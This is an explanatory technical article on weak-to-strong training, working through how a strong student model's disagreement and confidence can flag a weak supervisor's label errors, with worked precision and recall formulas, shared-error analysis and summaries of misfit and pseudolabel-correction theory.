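# Using a Strong Model's Confidence to Find a Weak Supervisor's Label Errors

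## Cheap labels, a stronger model and a few expert checks

Weak-to-strong training means teaching a capable AI model with labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer given for a training example, such as "positive" for a review or "has a gap" for a proof. The less capable source, which can be a person or a smaller model, is the *weak supervisor*. Its answers are *weak labels*, and the model that learns from them is the *strong student*. Some weak labels are wrong, and the student would answer some of those items correctly. Its disagreement with a label might therefore reveal a labeling error, although the student may be the one that is wrong.

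Developers might train a model on labels from someone less able than the model because better labels cost too much, or because no better labeller may exist. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, give the example of AI-written software, where labelling code as secure or subtly insecure would be extremely expensive. Recent models and benchmarks already require growing spending on subject-matter experts. For some tasks, even experts may not be able to give reliable labels. Companies shape chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. This works while raters can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could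 reliably say whether such a program does what the user asked or is safe to run.

Cheap labels are still useful. Mallen and Belrose price an accurate label at one dollar of a made-up currency and a weak label at ten cents, and look for the best way to spend a fixed budget on five two-class language tasks. Weak labels alone work best for budgets up to $64, and accurate labels alone work best from $1,024 upwards. Between roughly $256 and $512, the best purchase is a large batch of weak labels plus some accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose use their accurate labels on new examples, but an expert could spend the same time rechecking existing weak labels. This rechecking, called *expert review*, requires a way to choose which labels to recheck.

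### The experiment that made the problem testable

Nobody can yet provide correct answers for tasks beyond human ability, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They split a dataset in half, trained a small pretrained model on the correct labels, the *ground truth*, for the first half, and had it label the second half. They then trained a large pretrained model on those weak labels without showing it the ground truth. In a third run, they trained the same large model on ground truth instead and used its accuracy as the ceiling for what the model can do with good supervision.

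Questions that share a premise always stay in the same half, so the small model cannot label a question by relying on a memorized one with the same premise. The team tested this setup on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the preference data behind ChatGPT, using models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They turned every language dataset into a balanced two-class problem, where guessing scores 50%. The weak labels in these language tasks are probabilities (say, 0.7 for "yes") rather than bare answers.

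Burns and colleagues report the outcome as *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

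Measured PGRs vary a lot by task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, for a PGR of 0.46. On the reading-comprehension dataset BoolQ, the same pair had a PGR of 0.04. The PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. With a better supervisor that scored 83.8% on the science questions, one extra point of student accuracy adds about 0.10 to the PGR, compared with about 0.03 with GPT-2.

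PGR remains the standard metric. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student on a chat preference dataset. Two of the researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods, and a team of AI agents reached 0.97. But the agents had a server that a real weak supervisor would not have, to which they could submit predictions without limit and have them scored against ground truth.

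PGR is an average over a test set, so it can be high even when nobody knows which of the supervisor's labels were wrong. Finding those labels requires examining individual items.

### Four cases on one question

Many of these experiments use SciQ, a set of 13,679 multiple-choice science questions that crowd workers wrote from textbook passages (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*). To get a two-class problem, experimenters pair a question with one candidate answer and ask whether that answer is right. Lang and colleagues give the example "What forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides in air dissolve in rain?" with the proposed answer "acid snow". The right answer is acid rain, so the ground truth is "no". The supervisor and the student can each say "yes" or "no", which gives four possible combinations.

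| Case | Weak label | Student's prediction | What shows without ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | no | no | agreement |
| Only the supervisor wrong | yes | no | disagreement |
| Only the student wrong | no | yes | disagreement |
| Both wrong | yes | yes | agreement |

Anyone without the answer key can see only the last column. With two classes, a disagreement means that either the supervisor or the student is wrong, but not both, and it does not show which. If both wrongly accept acid snow, they have made a *shared error*, which comparing their answers cannot reveal. With four options, both can be wrong and still differ, so a comparison does expose some shared errors. The two accuracy figures alone do not determine how often each row occurs.

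By convention, the experiments also treat the answer key as final. One SciQ question asks for the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay, and the key gives alpha decay, following the textbook passage. That is reasonable for a source outside the body, but alpha decay is about the most dangerous kind if the source has been swallowed or inhaled. A student model that answered on that basis would be marked wrong.

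### Confidence, and two ways for it to be good

The two answers alone are not enough to tell the second row from the third. An observer could also use the student's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the weak label is "yes", it looks suspect when the student puts 0.97 on "no", but 0.55 on "no" is only weak evidence against it. Whether high confidence is a good reason to doubt the label depends on two separate properties of the confidence score.

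*Calibration* means that confidence matches how often answers are right, so nine in ten answers given with confidence 0.9 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compute it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by sorting predictions into ten equal groups by confidence and averaging the gaps between stated probability and actual frequency. *Discrimination* means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

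A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a model reports 0.7 on every question and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out this gap in the calibration measure. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which confidence never exceeds 0.001 but is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, so the AUC is 1.

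That second model is good enough for choosing which labels an expert should check, because only the order matters. Overruling a label without asking anyone requires comparing the student's chance of being right with the supervisor's, and a badly scaled confidence score doesn't help with that. Most published AUC figures also cover a whole test set, including easy items, whereas the items that matter here are those on which student and supervisor disagree. These aren't a random sample of the test set, so a score that ranks well overall may rank poorly among them.

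### Where to read the confidence

Before training a pretrained model on weak labels, one can show it a question with a proposed answer and read off the probability it gives to "True". Kadavath and colleagues did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Across the tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection, the biggest model was very well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. This is a problem for finding label errors, because the model's confident disagreements with the weak labels occur at those extremes. Accuracy and calibration both fell when the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities.

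The base model is attractive because the weak labels have not influenced it, but it may not help much. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods, which corrects labels with the base model's preferences, on Anthropic's Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They think the preferences were too faint to correct labels, and suspect that a better way of asking would have drawn out stronger ones.

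A student trained on weak labels gives a probability for each class directly. But training has pushed that probability towards the supervisor's answers, so high confidence may partly mean that the supervisor would give the same answer. Burns and colleagues counter this with an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that also pulls the student towards its own current prediction.

**A self-knowledge classifier.** Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from a model to each of a large set of trivia questions, graded them, and trained an extra output on the model to predict whether it would answer correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Its AUC was 0.86 on new trivia questions. On story completion, which it had not trained on, the AUC was 0.61, and adding that task to the training raised it to 0.85. Such a classifier therefore needs known correct answers to train on,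 preferably for questions like those it will be used on.

Lang and colleagues trained one on their 14-billion-parameter model. It gave 99.6% to an item about cancer and 13.4% to the acid snow item. They use the score as a cut-off. Above 0.8, the student trains on its own label, and below that it trains on an adjusted version of the weak label. They don't read the score as a literal probability. A 13.4% chance of being right would be odd on a two-class question, because the model could be right about 87% of the time by reversing its answers.

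One can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which requires no access to its internals. Kadavath and colleagues tried this as a way to get P(IK), but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the trained output. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) judges stated confidence only by its AUC, arguing that models often put these numbers on the wrong scale.

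### Two uses, two standards

When a student confidently disagrees with a weak label, can we use its confidence to tell which of the two is wrong? *Trust Functions* (2026) treats a closely related problem, identifying which weak labels are correct, as the key challenge once weak-to-strong training is framed as data selection. The second, more modest question is whether we can use confidence to choose which labels an expert should check when only a few checks are available.

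We can score an answer to either question by its precision and recall. A method *flags* a label when it marks it as probably wrong. *Precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. If a supervisor writes 1,000 labels, 200 of them wrong, and a method flags 100, of which 70 are wrong, precision is 70% and recall is 35%. An expert with time for 100 checks would correct 70 labels using these flags, against about 20 if the labels were picked at random. On a two-class task, if the method flags only labels the strong model disagrees with, the 130 remaining errors include every error the model shares with the supervisor.

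The two questions can easily have different answers. At 70% precision, automatic relabelling would spoil 30 good labels for every 70 bad ones it corrected, which is a poor result if mistakes are serious. The same precision would save a lot of work for an expert who reads each flagged item before changing anything.

Evidence on both questions comes mostly from experiments in which a small model stands in for the human, and Burns and colleagues concede that these differ from real human supervision in two ways. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a student trained on human labels could learn to give the human's answer, mistakes included. Today's students have had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the larger students seem to be worse at it. If a future student did learn to copy the human's mistakes, it would be confident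 in them, and those items would move from the second row of the table to the fourth, where nobody can see the errors.

The other difference is that pretraining data already contains human-level answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that simple science questions like SciQ's appear in some form in the GPT-4 series' training text. A student that firmly rejects acid snow may be drawing on text where people had already settled the question, and no such text exists for a problem beyond human ability. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise vision models pretrained without classification labels. The students still did significantly better than AlexNet. This result is reassuring about accuracy, but Burns and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how well a student's confidence would sort the disputed labels.

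## What disagreement and confidence can show in principle

For any set of items with two possible answers, such as a whole dataset, the questions on one topic, or all the items on which the student is about 90% confident, let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *s* the student's accuracy, and *b* the rate of shared errors (the fraction of items that both get wrong). These three numbers determine how often the supervisor is wrong when the two disagree.

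The supervisor errs on 1 − w of the items and shares b of those errors with the student, so it is the only one wrong on (1 − w) − b. By the same subtraction, the student is the only one wrong on (1 − s) − b. With two classes there are no other disagreements, so the disagreement rate D is

D = (1 − w) + (1 − s) − 2b

Now flag every weak label that the student disagrees with. A flag is correct when the supervisor made the mistake, so

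precision = ((1 − w) − b) / ((1 − w) + (1 − s) − 2b)

The wrong labels that escape are the shared errors, which gives

recall = 1 − b / (1 − w)

The difference between the two kinds of disagreement is always s − w, because b cancels. That allows a more useful form of the first formula:

precision = 1/2 + (s − w) / (2D)

Precision is above one half exactly when the student is more accurate than the supervisor on that set. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, however accurate they are. We can count D without an answer key, so we only need the accuracy gap to calculate precision. Recall is harder to calculate because it depends on b, which we can't count without an answer key.

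Shared errors also lower recall, and they raise precision if the student is more accurate than the supervisor. Each extra percentage point of b removes a point from both kinds of disagreement, so the gap between them, s − w, stays the same but becomes a larger share of a smaller total. For example, if the student is right on 95% of items, the supervisor is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items, and the flags have 83% precision and 95% recall. If both are wrong on 4% of items instead, precision is 94% and recall is 80%. Precision is higher partly because more of the mistakes are shared and therefore not flagged.

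### An easy band and a hard band

Two invented bands of items show how differently the same procedure can behave.

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy (s) | 95% | 60% |
| Supervisor's accuracy (w) | 80% | 60% |
| Both wrong (b) | 4% | 25% |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 16% | 15% |
| Only the student wrong | 1% | 15% |
| Precision of flags | 94% | 50% |
| Recall of flags | 80% | 37.5% |
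| Wrong labels among those they agree on | 5% | 36% |

On 1,000 easy items, replacing every disputed label with the student's answer corrects 160 labels and spoils 10. On 1,000 hard items, it corrects 150 and spoils 150. Across both bands, the flags have 66% precision, and relabelling raises label accuracy from 70% to 77.5%. The whole gain comes from the easy items, which can't be seen from the average over the dataset.

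Disagreement can help an expert choose which labels to check even in the hard band, where it is no use for automatic correction. A label picked at random there is wrong 40% of the time, and a disputed label is wrong 50% of the time. If the student is at least as accurate as the supervisor and the supervisor beats a coin toss, then at least half of the disputed labels are wrong, compared with less than half of all labels. Whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on the cost of a review. Checking only disputed labels would also miss 250 of the 400 wrong labels in the hard band, because the student agrees with them.

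### Why calibration is not enough

Confidence seems to help, since it picks out the items on which the student is likely to be right. A perfectly calibrated student is right on 90% of the items to which it gives confidence 0.9. That 90% is an average over all such items, including those where the student agrees with the weak label, so the label need not be wrong in 90% of the cases where they disagree.

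If the student is right on 90% of items, the supervisor is right on 85%, and both give the same wrong label on 5%, then the supervisor alone is wrong on 10% and the student alone is wrong on 5%. The student is therefore right in only two-thirds of their disagreements.

The student is still calibrated, because the 90% is an average over the band. The student and supervisor agree on 85% of the items, and the student is right on 94% of those. On the 15% where they disagree, it is right 67% of the time. A disagreement is evidence against the student because the supervisor is usually right too.

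With independent errors, the odds that the student is right in a dispute are

s / (1 − s) × (1 − w) / w

The student's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. Dividing these by the supervisor's odds of 17 to 3, from its 85% accuracy, leaves about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% chance that the student is right when the two disagree. The shared errors in the example raise this to 67%. If the supervisor were right on 95% of the band and both were wrong on 3%, the student would be right in only two out of nine disputes, even though it would still be perfectly calibrated. So how strongly a confidence of 0.9 counts as evidence against a label depends on how well the supervisor does on those same items.

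Raising the cut-off has the same problem. Items on which the student is 99% confident are probably also easier than average for the supervisor, so there will be fewer supervisor errors to find. Precision improves only if the higher cut-off removes a larger share of the errors that only the student makes than of those that only the supervisor makes. A high AUC over the whole test set does not ensure this. Confidence that matches accuracy on the disputed items would help, but establishing that it does requires the correct answers to some of them.

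### How large the shared errors might be

The examples above assumed values for b. One can estimate realistic values from how strongly two models' errors correlate. If the correlation is r, then

b = (1 − s)(1 − w) + r × √(s(1 − s)w(1 − w))

A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and the easy and hard bands in the table correspond to 0.34 and 0.38. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations for language models judging which of two responses is better, a two-class task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs from the RewardBench preference dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At those accuracies, disagreement between two of these models would expose only about 40% of either one's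 mistakes.

A weak-to-strong pair looks more like a frontier model paired with a small one, and the numbers for those pairs are much better. The average correlation between frontier models and open-weight models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters was only 0.07. The frontier models averaged 89% accuracy and the small models 66%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a shared-error rate of about 5%, precision of about 82% and recall of about 86%.

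Those figures probably overstate how well a trained student would do. None of the large judges had learned from the small ones' labels, and training on weak labels makes a student more likely to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The result also depends on the accuracy gap, which can be very small. On the safety preferences of PKU-SafeRLHF, Hossain and colleagues found the same two groups only three points apart, at 68% and 65%. If a pair with that gap disagreed on three items in ten, flags would have 55% precision.

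A smaller difference in ability would also cause problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, with only a slight further increase on harder questions. Even with the correlation held constant, two models share more errors on hard questions because both are wrong more often.

### More than two classes

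With three or more options, only some shared errors stay hidden. Let *a* be the fraction on which student and supervisor choose the same wrong answer. Then

recall = 1 − ab / (1 − w)

precision = ((1 − w) − ab) / ((1 − w) + (1 − s) − (1 + a)b)

Setting a = 1 gives back the two-class formulas. In the hard band, lowering a to 0.6 raises recall from 37.5% to 62.5% and precision from 50% to 62.5%. But the student is right in only 37.5% of the disputes, the supervisor is right in another 37.5%, and neither is right in the remaining 25%. A wrong label in a dispute therefore no longer implies that the student is right. Finding a wrong label helps an expert even if the student is also wrong, but automatic relabelling needs the student's answer to be correct.

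The value 0.6 is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and architectures.

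Attractive wrong options can push the figure higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At a = 0.87, recall in the hard band falls back to 46%, close to its two-class value. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

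### When misfit equals improvement

So far the accuracies have simply been inputs. Two lines of theory try to explain why a student should end up more accurate than its supervisor in the first place, and both involve disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay grade. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and define *misfit* as the average squared distance between the student's outputs and the weak labels it trained on. They prove that

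student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Under three assumptions, the student improves on the weak labels by the full amount of its disagreement with them. First, the functions that the student can learn must form a convex set, which means that the average of any two is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer. Second, the true function must be in that set, an assumption called *realizability*. Third, training must find the function in the set closest to the weak labels.

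The proof uses an inequality version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats each way of labelling the data as a point, with squared error as squared distance. The labellings the student can produce form a convex region that contains the truth, and the weak labels usually lie outside it. Training finds the point in the region nearest to the weak labels. At that point, the angle between the directions to the weak labels and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would stay inside the region and come closer to the weak labels. The side of the triangle opposite this angle runs from the weak labels to the truth, so its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

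Suppose two essays both deserve a 4, and the supervisor gives them a 4 and a 2. The student cannot tell the essays apart, so it gives both a 3. The supervisor's average squared error is 2, the misfit is 1, and the student's error is 1, as the theorem predicts. But the student disagrees with both grades by one point, even though only the second was wrong. The misfit equals the average improvement, but it does not identify which label to fix.

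Whether a student's misfit with its supervisor corresponds to a gain or a loss in accuracy also depends on which model is better equipped for the task, and that isn't always the larger one. In experiments on synthetic data and on molecular properties such as solubility, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain closely matched its misfit. When they swapped the roles in the synthetic task, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one, the misfit instead matched the accuracy the student lost. They got a similar reversal without swapping the networks by cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250, which led the larger network to learn the worse representation.

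The original theorem does not cover classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is large when a model gives the right class a low probability. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's predictions and the weak labels, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The student has to minimise this divergence with the two distributions in the reverse of their usual order in training. The guarantee applies to the loss, so it does not directly bound the number of wrong answers.

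Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments also show how much the theorem depends on realizability. On four language datasets, including SciQ and BoolQ, they trained larger GPT-2 models on labels from the smallest one. More misfit went with lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the exact theorem would rule out. A major reason was that even students trained on ground truth had substantial test loss. When they scored everything against the predictions of the best such student instead of the true answers, gain and misfit matched much more closely. Misfit therefore tracks progress towards what the student could have learned from good labels, and it offers no assurance about items the student would get wrong even with them.

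### When copying a mistake has a cost

The second explanation is that reproducing a wrong label can force a student to make other errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from groups of similar items, or *neighbours*, such as a film review and its paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor has mislabelled one review but correctly labelled many of its neighbours. A student that treats similar reviews alike can copy the mistake only by getting those neighbours wrong too, so its training error is lower if it learns the correct answer for the whole group. They call this *pseudolabel correction*, since a pseudolabel is another name for a weak label.

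For this to work, wrongly labelled items must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The condition is called *expansion*, and a number c measures it. If the student gets a given fraction of the correctly labelled items right, the neighbours of those items must include at least c times that fraction of the wrongly labelled ones. The student must also be *robust*, which means that it gives neighbours the same answer. For a perfectly robust student that fits the weak labels well enough, and within one true class, the theorem becomes

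student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class and must be below one half. With no expansion, c is 0 and the bound is trivial, because the student's error can never exceed its disagreements plus the supervisor's errors. Once c passes 2/3, the last term turns negative and the student must be wrong less often than it disagrees. A more general version allows for students that are robust only on average.

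The researchers tried this on film reviews with a deliberately crude supervisor, which called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model. Among truly negative reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 11%, expansion was high at 0.85, and the student was wrong on 4%. Among truly positive reviews, the supervisor was wrong on 33%, expansion was only 0.50, and the student was wrong on 35%, slightly more than the supervisor.

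The student disagreed with 29% of the labels in the second group, so it was not simply copying them. Putting the published error rates into the precision formula suggests that about 79% of disputed labels were wrong among the negative reviews, but only about 47% among the positive ones. These estimates are rough, since the student's figures are the worst of five training runs. Still, the same student trained on the same labels produced disagreements that were useful for negative reviews but slightly worse than useless for positive ones, where it disagreed more often.

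Like the misfit theorem, this bound applies to a group of items on average. It limits how many answers in the group are wrong but does not show whether any particular label is wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan give a statistical procedure for checking expansion from a finite sample, but it starts by separating correctly from incorrectly labelled items, which requires ground truth. The argument also does not cover cases where the supervisor mislabels a whole neighbourhood, because a student can then copy the mistake throughout it without conflicting with correct labels nearby.

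### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In the two-class case, a thought experiment suggests that unlabelled items can't make up for missing correct answers, however many there are. If the ground truth on every disputed item were reversed, the inputs, weak labels, predictions and confidence scores could all stay the same, but every supervisor error in a dispute would become a student error. Precision in the easy band would drop from 94% to 6%. Knowing in advance that the student is 95% accurate would rule out the reversed case, but that knowledge has to come from correct labels or from an assumption.

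*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that complete knowledge of the original labelled distribution is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data. Doing so also requires assumptions that already determine how the correct answers depend on the new inputs.

Some assumptions are strong enough to make accuracy estimable without labels. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, recover the accuracies of several two-class classifiers from their predictions alone if the classifiers satisfy standard independence conditions. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use logical constraints between classification tasks, such as two categories that cannot both apply, and assume that classifiers that agree are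 more likely to be right. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets. Neither approach suits a student trained on the supervisor's own labels, because the student's errors are not independent of the supervisor's and its agreement may be imitation.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the problem remains even if one can train as many students as one likes on unlimited unlabelled data. Their setting is the squared-error one of the misfit theorem, but without realizability. Each item has three independent features u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A supervisor labels every item with 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

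| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training the student | −1 | +3 |

Every observable quantity, including the misfit, is the same in both columns. The student has discarded something true in the first world and a mistake in the second. A method without clean labels cannot distinguish these worlds, so its worst-case chance of misjudging whether training helps is at least one half. If the example includes a second supervisor, the best weights for the two also swap, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

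For one supervisor, the missing information is only one number, the average product of the true answer and the part of the weak label that the student did not absorb. In the example, that part is v, and the average is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second. It can be estimated from correct labels on a random sample of items, and more labels are needed as the gain gets closer to zero. Li and Cai ran simulations that tested many such gains at once, and measured how many correct labels were needed to keep the chance of getting any sign wrong at 10%. They needed about 100 to 110 when every test depended on the same missing quantity. When the missing quantities were independent, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 quantities to 749 for 256. All their tests use synthetic data, and the theory covers linear learners rather than the full training of a language model.

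For two-class labels, the corresponding unknown is the accuracy gap s − w. An expert can estimate it by checking a random sample of disputed items, because D is already known and the share of disputed labels that are wrong is the precision. With a hundred checks, the expert can estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. The estimate applies only to the band the sample came from, so checking easy disputes doesn't show what share of labels are wrong in hard ones. Estimating recall also requires checking some labels that the student and the supervisor agree on.

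## Training experiments: does the student copy the wrong labels?

The shared-error rate b, an input to the formulas above, depends partly on training, because a student can learn to repeat its supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues first trained their students to fit the weak labels, with no added techniques. The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.20 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.50 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model must name the best move, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.40 when the two models were closer in size. On the ChatGPT preference data, it was usually about 0.10. Since these PGRs are mostly positive, the students must have avoided copying some wrong labels, but the averages don't show how many they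 did copy.

### How much copying there is

Burns and colleagues measured copying directly using *agreement*, the share of test items on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. After plain training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess and preference data, at every model size.

The comparison with accuracy matters because, with two classes, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong:

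agreement = w − (only the student wrong) + b

Agreement is higher than w exactly when b is larger than the share of items that only the student gets wrong, which means that most of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items, the student is right on 78%, and they agree on 80%. Both are wrong on 16% of items, and the student alone is wrong on 6%. Flagging every disagreement gives 70% precision but only 47% recall. If the same two models made independent errors, they would agree on only 61% of items, and the flags would have 60% precision and 78% recall.

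The student had never trained on these test items, so it could not have memorised their labels. It must have either learned a general pattern in the supervisor's errors or already had the same weakness before training.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did, most clearly on the items the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data, and they cite similar reports from research on training one network to match another. This helps with finding label errors, at least while the supervisor is a small model.

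### Overfitting within a single pass

A student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can overfit before it has seen any example twice, by learning to reproduce the supervisor's errors. This differs from the usual concern about overfitting, which is that a model memorises examples it has seen many times. On the preference data, when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy against ground truth often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first *epoch*, or pass through the data. When the gap was small, accuracy typically kept rising.

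Burns and colleagues estimated how much copying the wrong labels hurts the student by stopping training when ground-truth accuracy was highest. They call this cheating because a real developer would not have ground-truth labels. On preference data, stopping early in this way raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop, because the student's agreement with them also rises as it starts to copy their mistakes.

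More data does not stop a student from copying wrong labels, because with an unlimited supply of weak labels, a student flexible enough to fit them would imitate the supervisor perfectly. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways to keep a model from fitting its labels too closely, including stronger weight decay, dropout, small low-rank updates to the weights, and a loss designed for noisy labels. None gave a significant improvement, though the team did not fully tune them. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students worse at predicting the supervisor's labels, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate in the end.

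### The auxiliary confidence loss

Their most successful idea for the language tasks was to train the student partly on its own answers. At each step, the *auxiliary confidence loss* replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

The weak label is the supervisor's probability for "yes". The *hardened prediction* is the student's current probability for "yes", rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the hardened prediction counts in the target, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy against that target.

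Over the first 20% of training, α rises steadily from 0 to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student begins by learning the task from the weak labels and only later starts to learn from itself. Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each *batch*, the small group of items that the model processes in one training step, so that exactly half of the items fall above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. This prevents the student from drifting into answering "yes" to everything. The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

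The balancing rule can also produce hardened predictions that contradict the student's own. If more than half of a batch has probabilities above 0.65, an item at 0.6 falls in the lower half, and its hardened prediction is 0 even though the student gave "yes" the higher probability. Chance variation between batches makes this fairly common, even for a student that ranks every true "yes" above every true "no". A random batch of 32 items from a balanced dataset contains exactly 16 of each only 14% of the time, so an even split puts about 7% of items on the wrong side on average. With batches of 16, the figure is about 10%.

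### What the student's confidence does in the formula

Take an item with a weak label of 0.3, so the supervisor leans towards "no". Let α be 0.75 and the threshold 0.5. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the hardened prediction is 1 and the target is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, the hardened prediction is still 1 and the target is still 0.825. At 0.49, the target drops to 0.075. A student that barely leans towards "yes" gets the same target as one that is fairly sure, so training moves it much further. After enough steps, both students will report roughly 0.825. An observer who treats that number as evidence against the weak label is therefore relying mostly on a value set by the training formula.

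The remaining variation in the student's confidence comes largely from the supervisor. If a student fitted its targets exactly, its confidence on every item would be α plus (1 − α) times the probability the supervisor gives to the student's answer. With α at 0.75, confidence would lie between 0.75 and 0.875 on disputed items and between 0.875 and 1 on all others. Among disputed items, the student would be most confident where the supervisor was least sure. A real student does not fit its targets exactly, because what it learns on one item affects its answers on others, so some of its own uncertainty will remain, although the loss does nothing to preserve it.

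The size of α also determines whether the target favors the weak label or the student's prediction when the two disagree. If α is 0.5 or above, the target never favors the weak label, even if that label is 0 or 1. If the student disagrees with a weak label of 0.3 and the maximum α is 0.75, the target crosses 0.5 when α reaches about 0.29, roughly 8% of the way through training. The student's prediction at about that point tends to become fixed, because the target agrees with it from then on.

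### Losses that do use confidence

Other losses depend on how confident the student is. Burns and colleagues tried a *product loss*, whose target multiplies the student's and weak supervisor's probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the weak label is 0.3, a student probability of 0.8 gives a target of 0.63, and a student probability of 0.51 gives a target of 0.31.

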